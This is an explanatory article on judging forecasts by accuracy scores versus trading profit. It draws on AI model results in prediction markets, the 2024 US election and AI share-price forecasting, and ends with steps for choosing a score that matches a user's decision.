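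| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Bet at 50 cents | Expected profit per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.2625 | No | −$0.10 |
| 90% | 0.33 | Yes | +$0.10 |

The 45% forecast is much closer to the truth and has the better Brier score, but it is on the wrong side of the price. (Yang and colleagues swap the two models' labels between the claim and its proof, but the arithmetic is clear.)

At a price of 75 cents the result reverses. A bettor using the 45% forecast buys No, worth 40 cents, for 25 cents, while one using the 90% forecast buys Yes for 15 cents more than it is worth. The 45% forecast leads to the wrong bet at prices between 45 and 60 cents, and the 90% forecast at prices between 60 and 90 cents. The Brier score adds up the losses at all these prices, although a bettor faces only one of them at a time.

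Forecasters can also be skilled at different subjects. In *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, Li (2025) imagines one model that is much better at sports and another that is slightly better at finance. The sports model has the better Brier score overall. But if sports prices are already accurate and finance prices are not, the finance model makes more money.

### Prophet Arena in October 2025

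By 11 October 2025, Prophet Arena had results for 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports, with 72,136 contracts in total. Besides the Brier score, Yang and colleagues calculated the average return to a hypothetical bettor who stakes $1 on every contract, choosing Yes or No according to which looks cheaper given the model's forecast. A return of $1.00 means she breaks even.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average return on $1 |
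|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | $0.943 |
| Market price | 0.187 | $0.899 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | $0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | $0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | $0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | $0.805 |

None of these models, nor any others in the full results, broke even. GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than the market price and still lost about 6 cents per dollar. But a bettor who used the market's own price as her forecast lost 10 cents, so part of the loss was not due to the models.

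The rankings by Brier score and by return often differed. DeepSeek-R1 had by far the worst Brier score, 0.303, but it returned $0.884, more than Grok-4. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to breaking even, returning $0.982 with a middling Brier score of 0.193. Most of the returns have margins of error of 4 cents or more, so many of these gaps could be due to chance.

Staking $1 on every contract also makes small forecast errors costly when contracts are cheap. Suppose a contract costs 5 cents, the true chance is 4% and the forecast is 6%. This error adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score. But $1 buys 20 contracts worth 4 cents each, so a bettor who follows the forecast loses 20 cents on average. With a price of 50 cents, a true chance of 49% and a forecast of 51%, she loses only 2 cents on average from the same size of error.

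Several leading models were more accurate than the market price when the event was still far off, but traders reacted faster to news as the event approached. Yang and colleagues left out forecasts made in the last three hours, when access to the latest news matters more than reasoning.

### How many contracts to buy

A bettor can avoid the problem with cheap contracts by betting more when her forecast is further from the price. This is the proportional trader's rule, with the market price in place of zero. Let $m$ be the price, $p$ the forecast and $o$ the outcome, coded 1 or 0. If she buys $2(p-m)$ Yes contracts, or the same number of No contracts when $p$ is below $m$, her profit is

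$$2(p-m)(o-m) = \left[(m-o)^2-(p-o)^2\right] + (p-m)^2$$

The bracket is the score gap, which is how much better her forecast's Brier score is than the price's. The last term is the divergence, which depends only on how far her forecast is from the price. As before, she is guaranteed a profit before costs if her forecast beats the baseline, which here is the market price.

Researchers published this rule in July 2026 under the name "proper betting". Their version covers any proper score and events with many possible outcomes. They proved that it is essentially the only rule that guarantees a profit to everyone who beats the market's score. They also subtract a third term, the liquidity loss, because a large order uses up the cheapest offers and the bettor pays more for the rest.

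Liquidity can decide which forecast is more profitable. Some markets sell through an automated market maker, a program that raises the price with each contract sold. Suppose each contract raises the price by the same amount, and the bettor buys until the price reaches her forecast. The table applies these assumptions to the Prophet Arena example and adds a forecast that is exactly right.

| Forecast | Contracts bought | Score gap | Divergence | Profit if the price stays at 50 cents | Profit if her buying moves the price |
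|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.1 No | −0.0125 | 0.0025 | −$0.01 | −$0.0125 |
| 60% | 0.2 Yes | +0.01 | 0.01 | +$0.02 | +$0.01 |
| 90% | 0.8 Yes | −0.08 | 0.16 | +$0.08 | −$0.08 |

The bettor with the 90% forecast pushes the price from 50 to 90 cents and pays an average of 70 cents for contracts worth 60. With this kind of market maker, the liquidity loss exactly cancels the divergence. Only the score gap remains, so the Brier score ranks the three bettors correctly. Her exaggerated forecast, though in the right direction, would make money only if she were small compared with the market. Kalshi and Polymarket match buyers with sellers, so her loss on those exchanges would depend on how many contracts others were offering near the current price.

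Divergence from market prices doesn't create a profit by itself. If prices are fair and a forecaster's predictions are those prices plus random noise, the noise worsens her Brier score by exactly as much as it raises the divergence, and on average she breaks even before costs.

### Accurate forecasters who lose

*The Losing Winner* (Jang, Kim and Zhang, 2025) describes a language-model agent that predicts the market but loses money. Joshua Della Vedova answers the title question of *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* (2026) in its subtitle, "execution, not information". *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and changed only the choice and size of bets and the risk limits. These changes materially improved trading results, though the sample was modest.

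A bettor can lose money by betting only where a forecast differs most from the price, because a forecaster's largest disagreements with the market tend to include her worst mistakes. Suppose an event has five contracts, all priced at 50 cents. The forecaster correctly says 60% for four of them. For the fifth she says 62%, but the true chance is 45%. Her forecasts have a better expected Brier score than the prices do. A bettor who buys only the contract with the largest gap buys the fifth and loses an average of 5 cents on each one. A bettor who buys in proportion to the gaps, with 10 each of the first four and 12 of the fifth, makes an average of $3.40 in total.

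A bettor can also lose money by following the Kelly criterion, which sets the share of her money to stake for the fastest long-run growth if her probabilities are right. If she gives an event probability $p$ and a Yes contract costs $m<p$, she stakes $(p-m)/(1-m)$ of her money. Her money is then multiplied by $p/m$ if the event happens and by $(1-p)/(1-m)$ if it does not. Over many bets, it grows only if her forecasts beat the prices on the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does.

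Suppose a market prices frost at 20 cents every night, which matches the forecaster Flat's predictions. The forecaster Bold has a better Brier score than Flat, and a proportional bettor following him would make 16 cents a night on average. But under the Kelly rule, a bettor who is certain stakes everything, so one who followed Bold would lose all her money on the frosty night that he called safe.

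A forecast in the right direction can still cost a Kelly bettor most of her money. If a contract that pays $1 is priced at 50 cents and the forecast is 90%, she stakes 80% of her money on each bet. If the true chance is 60% and she wins six bets out of ten, $100 becomes about $5. With the correct forecast, she would stake 20% each time and end with about $122.

### Tests on 94,453 forecasts

The researchers who developed proper betting compared these rules using 94,453 forecasts by 18 AI models or versions of them on Kalshi and Polymarket events. They simulated bets at the prices available at the time and assumed the bets did not move prices. The score gap and divergence in the table are percentages of the money staked, so they add up to the return from proportional betting, apart from rounding. The letters mark different prompts given to the same model.

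| Model | Score gap | Divergence | Return, bets in proportion to the gap | Return, largest gap in each event only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +11.7 | 27.2 | +38.9% | +8.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +12.3 | 16.7 | +29.0% | −19.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +10.9 | 15.9 | +26.7% | −13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −15.4 | 32.2 | +16.8% | −3.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (D) | −23.8 | 23.6 | −0.2% | −15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | −65.0 | 64.8 | −0.2% | −12.7% |

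Claude Fable 5 was more accurate than the market, but a bettor who sided with it where the two disagreed most would have lost 19% of her stakes. Kelly betting lost everything with 17 of the 18 models. That test may have been unfair to Kelly betting, because the formula the researchers give divides by $1-m$ for all bets, where $m$ is the market price. The right divisor for a No bet is $m$. At a price of 95 cents and a forecast of 85%, their formula stakes twice the bettor's money on No, when the right stake is about 11% of it.

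Five of the 18 models scored better than the market, and all five made money with proportional betting. The algebra guarantees that profit, so the results don't test the rule, but they are evidence that some newer models can beat the market prices, which Prophet Arena's earlier models barely did.

GPT-5.5 (B) returned 16.8% even though its scores were worse than the market's. Its forecasts must have been on the right side of the price often enough, or by enough, to make up for being exaggerated. But the confidence interval for the return runs from 2% to 33%, and two other prompts for the same model returned 7.3% and −0.2%. Thirteen entries scored worse than the market, so one of them could show a good return by luck. Most of the thirteen looked more like GPT-5.4, whose score gap and divergence almost cancelled out, as they would if its disagreements with the market were random noise.

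The researchers also created four artificial forecasters with the same Brier score on the same contracts. When all four were equally far behind the market, their losses under proportional betting ranged from 30% to 77% of the money staked. The forecaster that stayed closest to the price lost the most. Small disagreements with the price change the Brier score only slightly, so this forecaster could fall that far behind only by being on the wrong side nearly every time.

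A live test followed in April and May 2026. Gemini 3 traded on Kalshi for 26 days, starting with $200 and ending with $360.67 after $26.31 in fees. Only 50.9% of its trades won. Its 80% gain falls to 24% without the three best and three worst trades. One of the researchers works at Kalshi, which benefits if people believe skilled forecasters can profit there. The researchers say the test was meant to check whether the method could work with real fees and limited liquidity, and it was too small to show more than that.

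### Does profit measure forecasting skill?

In *Foresight Arena*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue that profit is the wrong way to compare AI forecasters because it mixes forecasting with timing, bet size and appetite for risk. They cite Prediction Arena, an experiment in which six language models traded with real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 31% on Kalshi, while losses on Polymarket averaged only 1.1%. It is hard to attribute such a large difference between exchanges to forecasting ability.

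Share trading has a similar problem. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) found that none of the agents it tested earned a statistically significant return beyond what came from their exposure to the market.

Agents in Foresight Arena submit probabilities without trading. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract each agent's Brier score from the market price's and call the result the Alpha Score, which is the same as the score gap. Five language models each made about 350 forecasts between January and April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest Alpha Score, +0.0049, and GLM-4.7 had the lowest, −0.0077. None was significantly better than the market.

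Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it would take about 5,600 forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.005, compared with about 350 for an edge of 0.02. They assume forecasts that are typically 15 points from the price.

Whether the bets are profitable is a different question, and it could be answered with far fewer bets. The profit from proportional betting is the Alpha Score plus the divergence, which the bettor knows before the event. Profit is therefore as noisy as the Alpha Score but has a higher average. With forecasts 15 points from the price, the divergence is 0.0225, so an Alpha Score of 0.005 means an average profit of 0.0275. By the same formula, about 180 bets would be enough to detect that profit before costs.

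A forecast can make money for a bettor and still do worse than the market price on the Brier score, for the same reason that currency models lose to the no-change forecast when they exaggerate moves more than twofold. If the price is 50 cents and the forecast is 65%, a bettor who buys will make money on average if the true chance is above 50%, but the forecast will beat the price on average only if the true chance is above 57.5%.

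Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's objection is a good reason not to rank forecasters by the profits they make with different strategies, but it applies much less when every forecaster's bets follow one fixed rule. Their score would rank the 45% forecast above the 90% one in the Prophet Arena example, which is the wrong order for anyone trading small sums at 50 cents.

### The 2024 US election

In some comparisons the Brier score and profit agree. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored forecasts of the 2024 US election from early October, when Kalshi first listed election contracts, to election day. For each forecaster, they also simulated a trader who believed the forecasts and bought one contract a day at Kalshi's price, on the side the forecaster favoured. Kalshi supplied data for the study. Returns are in cents per dollar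 staked, before fees.

| Forecaster | National race: Brier score | Return | Seven battleground states: Brier score | Return | Senate: Brier score | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | +73 | 0.167 | +49 | 0.090 | +5 |
| Betfair Exchange | 0.176 | +51 | 0.191 | −36 | | |
| Bookmakers | 0.179 | +33 | 0.195 | −45 | | |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | | 0.182 | | 0.090 | |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | −92 | | | | |
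| The Economist | 0.252 | −100 | 0.213 | −50 | 0.108 | −7 |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | −92 | 0.230 | −83 | 0.094 | +5 |

Silver Bulletin, The Economist and FiveThirtyEight forecast from polls, while the others are betting markets. In the national race and the battleground states, forecasters with better Brier scores also earned more. The Senate races were a small exception, where a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight would have earned 5 cents per dollar even though its Brier score was slightly worse than Kalshi's.

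Accuracy and profit agree almost automatically in the national race. Once an event has happened, the higher of two probabilities has the better Brier score, and a trader whose forecast was above the price has made money. Donald Trump won, so any forecaster who gave him a higher chance than Kalshi did on a given day beat Kalshi on both measures. The two can disagree only when forecasts cover several events, or when a forecaster is above the price on some days and below it on others. Thirty days of forecasts for one race are also far from thirty independent tests, and Trump won all seven battleground states, so the results there are weak evidence of how often accuracy and profit agree in general.

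The House races better illustrate when forecasts are valuable. Kalshi listed 24 of them only six days before the election, and traders spent just $236,000 on them. FiveThirtyEight's Brier score on these races was 0.192, against 0.241 for Kalshi, and a trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's forecasts would have earned 58 cents per dollar. In the national race, where traders spent $168 million on Kalshi's two main contracts, the same trader would have lost 92 cents per dollar. This is Li's sports and finance example with real data, since following the forecasts would have made money where the price was weak. However, six days of thin trading is not much evidence, and a trader could not have staked large sums without moving those prices.

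### Scores that reward copying the price

ForecastBench, a public ranking run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with people, including superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its main measure is the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier score}}\right)\times 100\%$$

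On the Brier Index, a perfect forecaster scores 100%, and one who always says 50% scores 50%. Kučinskas and colleagues warn that the index is not a percentage of correct answers, though it looks like one. Suppose a forecaster says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that does not. She is on the right side of 50% every time, but her Brier score is 0.49², or 0.2401, and her Brier Index is only 51%.

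Suppose a forecaster is always on the right side of 50%, but only by one point. Her forecasts reliably help a bettor only when prices are near 50 cents. If every contract costs 50 cents, a bettor who follows her wins every bet and doubles the stake each time. If an event that is going to happen is priced at 60 cents, a bettor who follows her 51% forecast buys No and loses the stake.

Kučinskas and colleagues also say that the index is strictly proper because it ranks average scores in the same order as the Brier score. A reader commented that this does not follow. With a single question, the index is 100 minus the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, in percentage points. This is not a proper score, because forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as the number of questions grows, so it matters little for a ranking based on hundreds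 of them.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites, and forecasters can see the market's price as it stood ten days before their forecast is due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculated that a forecaster who copied that price would have scored a Brier Index of 70.93 on the market questions in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 75.6, and the best AI system, Cassi, scored 76.6. ForecastBench's own test models averaged about 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better by copying it unchanged.

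Dominus then tested 527 forecasters against the market price on 423,396 forecasts. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 of them were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi and the superforecasters had the strongest evidence in their favour, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before the correction. Dominus gives these results some weight because other people had singled out both before the analysis. The comparison is strict because it uses the price on the day the forecast was due, which is more accurate than the older price that forecasters saw.

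The index is also hard to compare over time. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they made their forecasts in July 2024 and never changed them. The scale had changed because the pool of questions had become harder.

A copy of the current price, like a no-change forecast of a currency, never gives a bettor a reason to trade. A copy of an old price can be worse, because it does give her reasons to trade. Suppose a contract has risen from 40 to 60 cents over the past ten days on real news. A model that still forecasts 40% leads her to buy No at 40 cents. If the new price is fair, she breaks even on average before fees, so over many such bets she loses what she pays in fees. Her model could still have a Brier Index of about 71, higher than three quarters of the ForecastBench entries.

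## Share-price forecasts by AI models judged by hit rate

A model that copies a market price can score well without helping anyone trade. Similarly, a share-price model can get a good hit rate just by predicting a rise every time, because shares rise more often than they fall. Some researchers still treat a high hit rate as proof that a model is useful. *Not All News Is Equal* (2026), a study of aluminium prices, takes a hit rate consistently above 50% as a sign of "a systematic edge" in trading.

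### An 80% hit rate in a rising market

*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) investigated a hit rate of about 80% from an early version of the same project, which adapts TimesFM, Google's general-purpose forecasting model, to daily share prices by training only a small number of added weights. The training score combined squared error with a term for direction.

Cheung first recreated the early conditions by training on prices from 2014 to 2023 and testing on 2024 to 2026. The model had to predict whether each share would be higher or lower after 128 trading days, or about six months. On shares it had not seen in training, it was right 62.6% of the time, while always predicting "up" was right 70.4% of the time. The early figure of 77.8% came from only about 45 forecasts. Always predicting "up" would do at least that well on 45 independent forecasts roughly one time in six, and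 more often if the shares moved together.

The main test covered current members of the Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 share indices over three periods between 2020 and 2026. Cheung kept about a fifth of the shares out of training altogether. The table shows the hit rate on those shares minus the hit rate of the always-up rule, in percentage points.

| Trading days ahead | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
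| Nasdaq-100, adapted model | +3.6 | +6.1 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −8.1 |
| Nasdaq-100, original TimesFM | −4.7 | −0.7 | −5.3 | −6.2 | −15.1 |
| S&P 500, adapted model | +0.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| S&P 500, original TimesFM | −2.4 | −2.2 | −7.4 | −8.0 | −12.5 |

The margins of error for the adapted model's results include zero at every horizon, and Cheung concludes that it has no skill at predicting direction. Training a separate version for each industry made the results worse. Adapting the model reduced its average absolute error by 7% on the S&P 500 and 5% on the Nasdaq-100, but that only brought it level with a naive forecast.

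Subtracting the always-up rate is a strict test that can hide real skill. The interest-rate adviser Nimble was right 64% of the time, but rates rose in 70% of months, so she would score −6 points even though some firms would gain by following her. Hidden skill is unlikely to be the explanation here, because on the S&P 500 shares the adapted model had mostly turned into the always-up rule. It disagreed with that rule in only 5, 5 and 20 of the few hundred 128-day forecasts in each test period.

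Using current index members probably makes the always-up rule look better than it would have been for an investor at the time, because companies that did badly have dropped out of the indices. Cheung acknowledges this, and also that the 128-day results include too few disagreements to test for significance.

### When 97.6% is below average

The effect is stronger over longer periods. In *A Hybrid LSTM–XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction*, Mostafa, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) forecast 14 large US shares. They used a neural network (an LSTM) to summarise the last 60 days of trading, then fed its output into XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The data start in 2010 and the test period ends in June 2016, so the test period falls within a long rise in share prices.

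| Trading days ahead | Model's hit rate | Always-up hit rate | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 57.0% | 59.9% | −0.04 |
| 90 | 64.4% | 72.4% | −0.11 |
| 252 | 84.9% | 91.2% | −0.21 |
| 365 | 97.6% | 97.8% | −0.21 |

The model did worse than the always-up rule at every horizon, and its R² was negative throughout. Mostafa and colleagues say the hit rate is not evidence of forecasting skill. They suggest that future work rank shares against each other, which would remove the effect of a market that lifts nearly all of them.

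The hit rate can also make a broken model look good. Mostafa and colleagues describe the neural network's 30-day hit rate of 40.1%, when tested on its own, as worse than chance. Returns were positive 59.9% of the time, so a model would score 40.1% by predicting a fall every time. For 12 of the 14 shares, the hit rates of the network alone and XGBoost alone add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one always predicted a fall and the other always predicted a rise. On Goldman Sachs shares, the network scored 61.3% and XGBoost 38.7%, probably only because the share fell over most of the 30-day periods in the test.

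### 918 experiments on hourly prices

Over a few hours, prices have almost no upward trend to inflate the hit rate. Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, compared nine types of neural network on hourly prices of four cryptocurrencies, four currency pairs and four share indices. Each network forecast the next 4 or the next 24 hours. After 270 runs to choose settings, Saidd trained each network three times for each asset and horizon, making 648 final runs. All the networks were trained to minimise squared error and tested on the last 15% of each price history.

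The networks differed greatly in accuracy. ModernTCN, which looks for patterns over stretches of time, had the lowest root mean squared error in 18 of the 24 combinations of asset and horizon. But the average hit rate was 50.08%, and the averages by network, type of asset and horizon were all close to 50%. The table shows some results for the share indices, with errors in index points averaged over both horizons.

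| Network | Root mean squared error | Hit rate, 4 hours | Hit rate, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernTCN | 111 | 50.3% | 50.0% |
| TimeXer | 114 | 50.9% | 50.2% |
| N-HiTS | 135 | 50.8% | 49.9% |
| TimesNet | 173 | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| LSTM | 1,549 | 49.9% | 50.0% |

The LSTM's error was 14 times ModernTCN's, but the two models were about equally unhelpful to a trader who needed to know which way prices would move. TimeXer's 50.9% was the highest of the 54 average hit rates, and with that many averages, chance could easily produce one that high.

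Saidd offers two explanations and says that the experiment can't separate them. Hourly prices may contain almost no information about the next move, or training on squared error may pull forecasts so close to the average that their direction means little. The second explanation needs care, because making forecasts smaller does not by itself change their direction, as Far × 0.3 showed. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026) gives a formula for the hit rate when forecasts and outcomes are normally distributed around zero with a correlation of $r$:

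$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

In this formula, the hit rate depends on the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, not on the size of the forecasts. A correlation of 0.05 gives a hit rate of 51.6%, and a hit rate of 50.08% corresponds to a correlation of only 0.0025. Training on squared error could therefore explain the low hit rate only if it made the networks miss a signal, since smaller forecasts alone would not lower it. Cheung's adapted model, whose training score included a term for direction, also showed no skill, though it forecast different prices over much longer periods.

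Saidd's hit rate compares the forecast and actual price from one hour to the next. A trader who holds an index for 24 hours needs to know whether the index will end higher than it started. A network could be better or worse at predicting that than at predicting the individual hours.

### Many small wins and a few large losses

The hit rate counts every correct call equally, however much it earns. Suppose a trader gains 1 on 90% of her trades and loses 15 on the other 10%. Her hit rate is 90%, but she loses money, with an average result of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 15 = −0.6 per trade. Someone who took the other side of every trade would have a hit rate of 10% and gain an average of 0.6 per trade, before trading costs.

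*Not All News Is Equal* argues that models with low hit rates and positive returns often depend on excessive risk or on market conditions that won't last. This can happen, but the trader with a 90% hit rate is also taking a large risk, which is harder to see. She has a 35% chance of making ten trades in a row without a loss, so a short record could easily make her look excellent.

A strategy that wins on fewer than half its days can be profitable if its wins are large enough. *WaVeFuse* (2026) describes a model that trades the German share index and makes a profit on 46.6% of its trading days. Its total gains were 1.62 times its total losses, so its average win was almost twice its average loss.

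The same model reportedly predicts the index's direction correctly 70.5% of the time, which is hard to believe. The explanation given is that a day counts as a win only if it returns more than 0.01%, but very few of the index's daily moves are smaller than that. By Zhang's formula, a daily hit rate of 70.5% would also mean a Sharpe ratio of about 5, roughly ten times the stock market's.

### The median and the mean

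A forecaster who wants the most hits should predict a rise whenever a rise is more likely than a fall, which is when the median return is above zero. A trader who buys or sells one unit makes money on average only if the mean return is positive when she buys or negative when she sells. For the 90% trader, the median result is +1 and the mean is −0.6.

For single shares, the difference often goes the other way. A share can lose at most 100% of its value but can gain much more, so a few large gains pull the mean return above the median. Suppose a share's price follows the lognormal distribution that analysts often assume, with a median yearly return of −1% and a volatility of 40%. The share falls in 51% of years, but its average return is about +7%. A forecaster judged by her hit rate should predict a fall, while an investor who can spread her money over many such shares should buy.

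Squared error does better than hit rate here, because a forecaster minimises expected squared error by reporting the mean. A model trained only to get the direction right would learn to predict the sign of the median return.

### Which side of 50%

Hit rate scores a probability forecast only on whether it falls on the right side of 50%. A forecaster who believes that the chance of a rise is 52% can expect to be right 52% of the time whether she reports 51%, 52% or 99%. Hit rate is therefore a proper score but not a strictly proper one, and it gives her no reason to report her confidence honestly.

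Someone who gave a 0% chance of frost every night would have the same 80% hit rate as the frost forecaster Flat, who says 20%. But a fruit grower who followed the 0% forecasts would never protect her trees and would lose 1.90 over the ten nights, compared with 0.40 if she followed Flat.

### Predictable direction without predictable returns

Direction can be partly predictable even if nobody can predict when average returns will be higher. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, showed that changes in volatility are enough, as long as the expected return is not zero. If returns are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and volatility $\sigma$, then

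$$P(\text{rise}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. With a mean daily return of 0.05% and a volatility of 1%, the chance of a rise is $\Phi(0.05)$, or about 52%. If volatility falls to 0.5%, it is $\Phi(0.1)$, or about 54%. The mean has not changed, but on calm days less of the distribution lies below zero. Volatility is much easier to forecast than returns, because calm days tend to follow calm days.

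A trader who buys one unit every day earns 0.05% on average on calm days, the same as on other days. Her hit rate is higher on calm days, but her gains on winning days are smaller.

Other users can benefit from the volatility forecast. By the holding rule given earlier, a mean-variance investor should hold four times as much on the calm days, because the variance is a quarter as large. A bettor who could always buy a contract on a rise for 52 cents would gain 2 cents on average by buying on calm days and nothing by buying on the others. The hit rate would not reflect this forecaster's skill, because a rise is more likely than a fall every day and she always calls "up". The Pesaran–Timmermann test can't assess her either, because she always makes the same call.

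The formula also explains why the always-up rule does so well over long periods. If daily returns are independent, the mean return grows in proportion to the number of days, but volatility grows only with its square root. With a daily mean of 0.05% and a volatility of 1%, the chance of a rise is 52% over one day, 59% over 21 days and 71% over 128 days. Saidd's hourly data for the S&P 500 have a mean of about 0.002% and a volatility of 0.235%, so the chance of a rise over one hour is only 50.3%.

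### Ordinary days and rare ones

Hit rate weights every call equally, which matters most when a few large moves account for much of the profit. Batchelor distinguishes ordinary small movements from occasional large changes, and a forecaster may be good at predicting one and bad at the other. Suppose a price moves by 0.5 on 95 of 100 days and by 6 on the other five. One forecaster, Ripple, is good on the ordinary days, and another, Surge, is good on the rare ones. Their customers buy or sell one unit a day.

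| Forecaster | Right on ordinary days | Right on rare days | Hit rate | Customer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple | 57 of 95 | 1 of 5 | 58% | −8.5 |
| Surge | 47 of 95 | 4 of 5 | 51% | +17.5 |

Surge has a lower hit rate than Ripple but earns much more, all of it on the rare days. The evidence of Surge's skill is weak, though, because guessing by coin toss would get at least four of the five rare days right about one time in five. Ripple's record on ordinary days is also only about two standard errors better than chance.

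The article containing Batchelor's argument links it to the similar advice that, in forecasting demand, exceptional periods may need both a different model and a different accuracy score from ordinary ones. For example, in one of the share studies, the model built by Mostafa and colleagues rated Nvidia a "strong sell" in June 2016, just before the company's growth took off.

### Weighting each call by the size of the move

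The score that Oliver Blaskowitz and Helmut Herwartz recommend in *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* repairs this fault. In a simple version, a correct call earns the size of the move and a wrong call loses it:

$$\text{directional value} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \text{sign}(x_i)\,y_i$$

This is the sign trader's average profit, and it ranks forecasts in the same order as the threshold loss at zero. Scoring wrong calls as zero instead of negative would not change the order. The 90% trader scores −0.6, Ripple −0.085 and Surge +0.175.

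Blaskowitz and Herwartz describe the measure as a complement to squared error. *A Forecast Evaluation of PCA-Based Adaptive Forecasting Schemes* (Blaskowitz, 2009) uses the same approach alongside squared error and the hit rate to compare 100 models of euro swap rates, the fixed interest rates that banks exchange for variable ones.

Weighting by size does not remove the effect of a rising market. In a market that returns 0.05% a day, the always-up rule has a directional value of 0.05%, so a model needs to beat 0.05% rather than zero.

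Hit rate also ignores the size of the forecast, so it gives Far and Far × 0.3 the same score. That is right for the sign trader but not for the mean-variance investor, who did far better with the smaller forecasts. Hit rate ignores trading costs too. If buying and selling costs 0.1%, a forecast of +0.01% is no reason to trade, yet hit rate counts it as a call to buy. A trader who pays such costs needs a score that counts only the trades she would still make after costs.

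Finally, the weights make the score noisier, because it can depend on a handful of large moves. Cheung's long-horizon share forecasts had the opposite problem, since too few of them differed from the always-up rule. In either case, related forecasts add to the uncertainty. *Testing the value of directional forecasts in the presence of serial correlation* (Blaskowitz and Herwartz, 2014) found that the usual tests, including Pesaran and Timmermann's, indicate skill too often when successive observations are correlated. It describes tests that allow for this, including one that repeatedly resamples the data. *Categorical Forecasts and Non-Categorical Loss Functions* (2020) introduces another test of up-or-down forecasts, for users who care about the return as well as its direction.

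## Choosing a score that matches the decision

No single score suited every user in the seven cases, because the users acted on their forecasts in different ways. The table lists each user's action and threshold, and whether the more accurate forecasts were also more useful.

| Case | Action | Threshold or sizing rule | What the error score missed | Did the rankings part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bill rates | Buy or sell a futures contract | The rate the futures price implies | Which side of that rate the forecast fell on | Yes for Leitch and Tanner, mostly not for Batchelor |
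| Exchange rates | Buy or sell a currency | Today's rate or the forward rate | Correct direction in models that exaggerated the moves | Often at twelve months, less at six |
| Stock-market returns | Hold more or less of the market | Forecast return divided by variance | Good timing in forecasts that were too large | Yes, but the profits had a simple source |
| M6 contest | Buy or short 100 assets | An asset's expected rank among the 100 | The difference between predicting volatility and predicting direction | Almost no correlation for Makridakis and colleagues, and luck explains much of it |
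| Electricity | Choose a market, or the hours to charge a battery | A price gap of zero, or the order of the hours | The order of prices within a day | Often in day-ahead auctions, less in intraday trading |
| Prediction markets | Buy Yes or No | The market price | Which side of the price the forecast fell on | Often for Yang and colleagues, not in the 2024 national race |
| AI share-price forecasts | Buy or sell | No change in price | The lack of any skill at direction | Errors differed up to 14-fold for Saidd, hit rates hardly at all |

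In four of the cases, a market set the threshold, through a futures price, a forward rate, the price in a second electricity market or the price of a Yes contract. A forecaster who doesn't know that price can't tell which errors will matter, so the user has to choose the score.

### Six steps from the decision to the score

Suppose an importer must pay one million units of a foreign currency in three months. Each unit costs $1.00 today. She can buy the currency forward now at $1.02 per unit, or wait and pay the market price then.

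1. **Name the action.** She buys forward or she waits.
2. **Find the threshold or sizing rule.** Her threshold is the forward price of $1.02. A forecast of $1.01 is a reason to wait, even though it correctly predicts a rise from today's rate.
3. **Write down the loss.** If she waits and the currency ends at $1.05, she pays $30,000 more than she had to. If she buys forward and it ends at $1.00, she overpays by $20,000.
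4. **Choose a score that rewards the forecast this loss needs.** Her loss is the gap between the outcome and the forward price whenever the forecast falls on the wrong side. That is the threshold loss at $1.02, and a forecast of the mean serves her best.
5. **Fix a baseline.** She could always buy forward or always wait without paying for a forecast, so a forecaster has to beat both policies.
6. **Check how much data the comparison requires.** A forecaster who picks the cheaper option 55% of the time needs about 385 independent decisions to stand clearly above chance. With four payments a year, that is 96 years.

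The last step shows that the importer cannot judge a forecaster from her own payments. She could look at his record on other currencies and in earlier years, but currencies that move together provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

If she could buy any fraction of the currency forward, she would need a rule for how much to buy instead of a threshold for whether to buy, and the right score would change. The table matches scores to the most common uses of a forecast.

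| How the user acts | What she needs from the forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Switches at one known threshold | The right side of the threshold | Threshold loss there |
| Sizes positions according to risk | The mean, especially when risk is low | Squared error divided by variance |
| Chooses when to act | The order of the hours or days | A measure of order |
| Loses more from a shortage than a surplus | A quantile | Quantile score |
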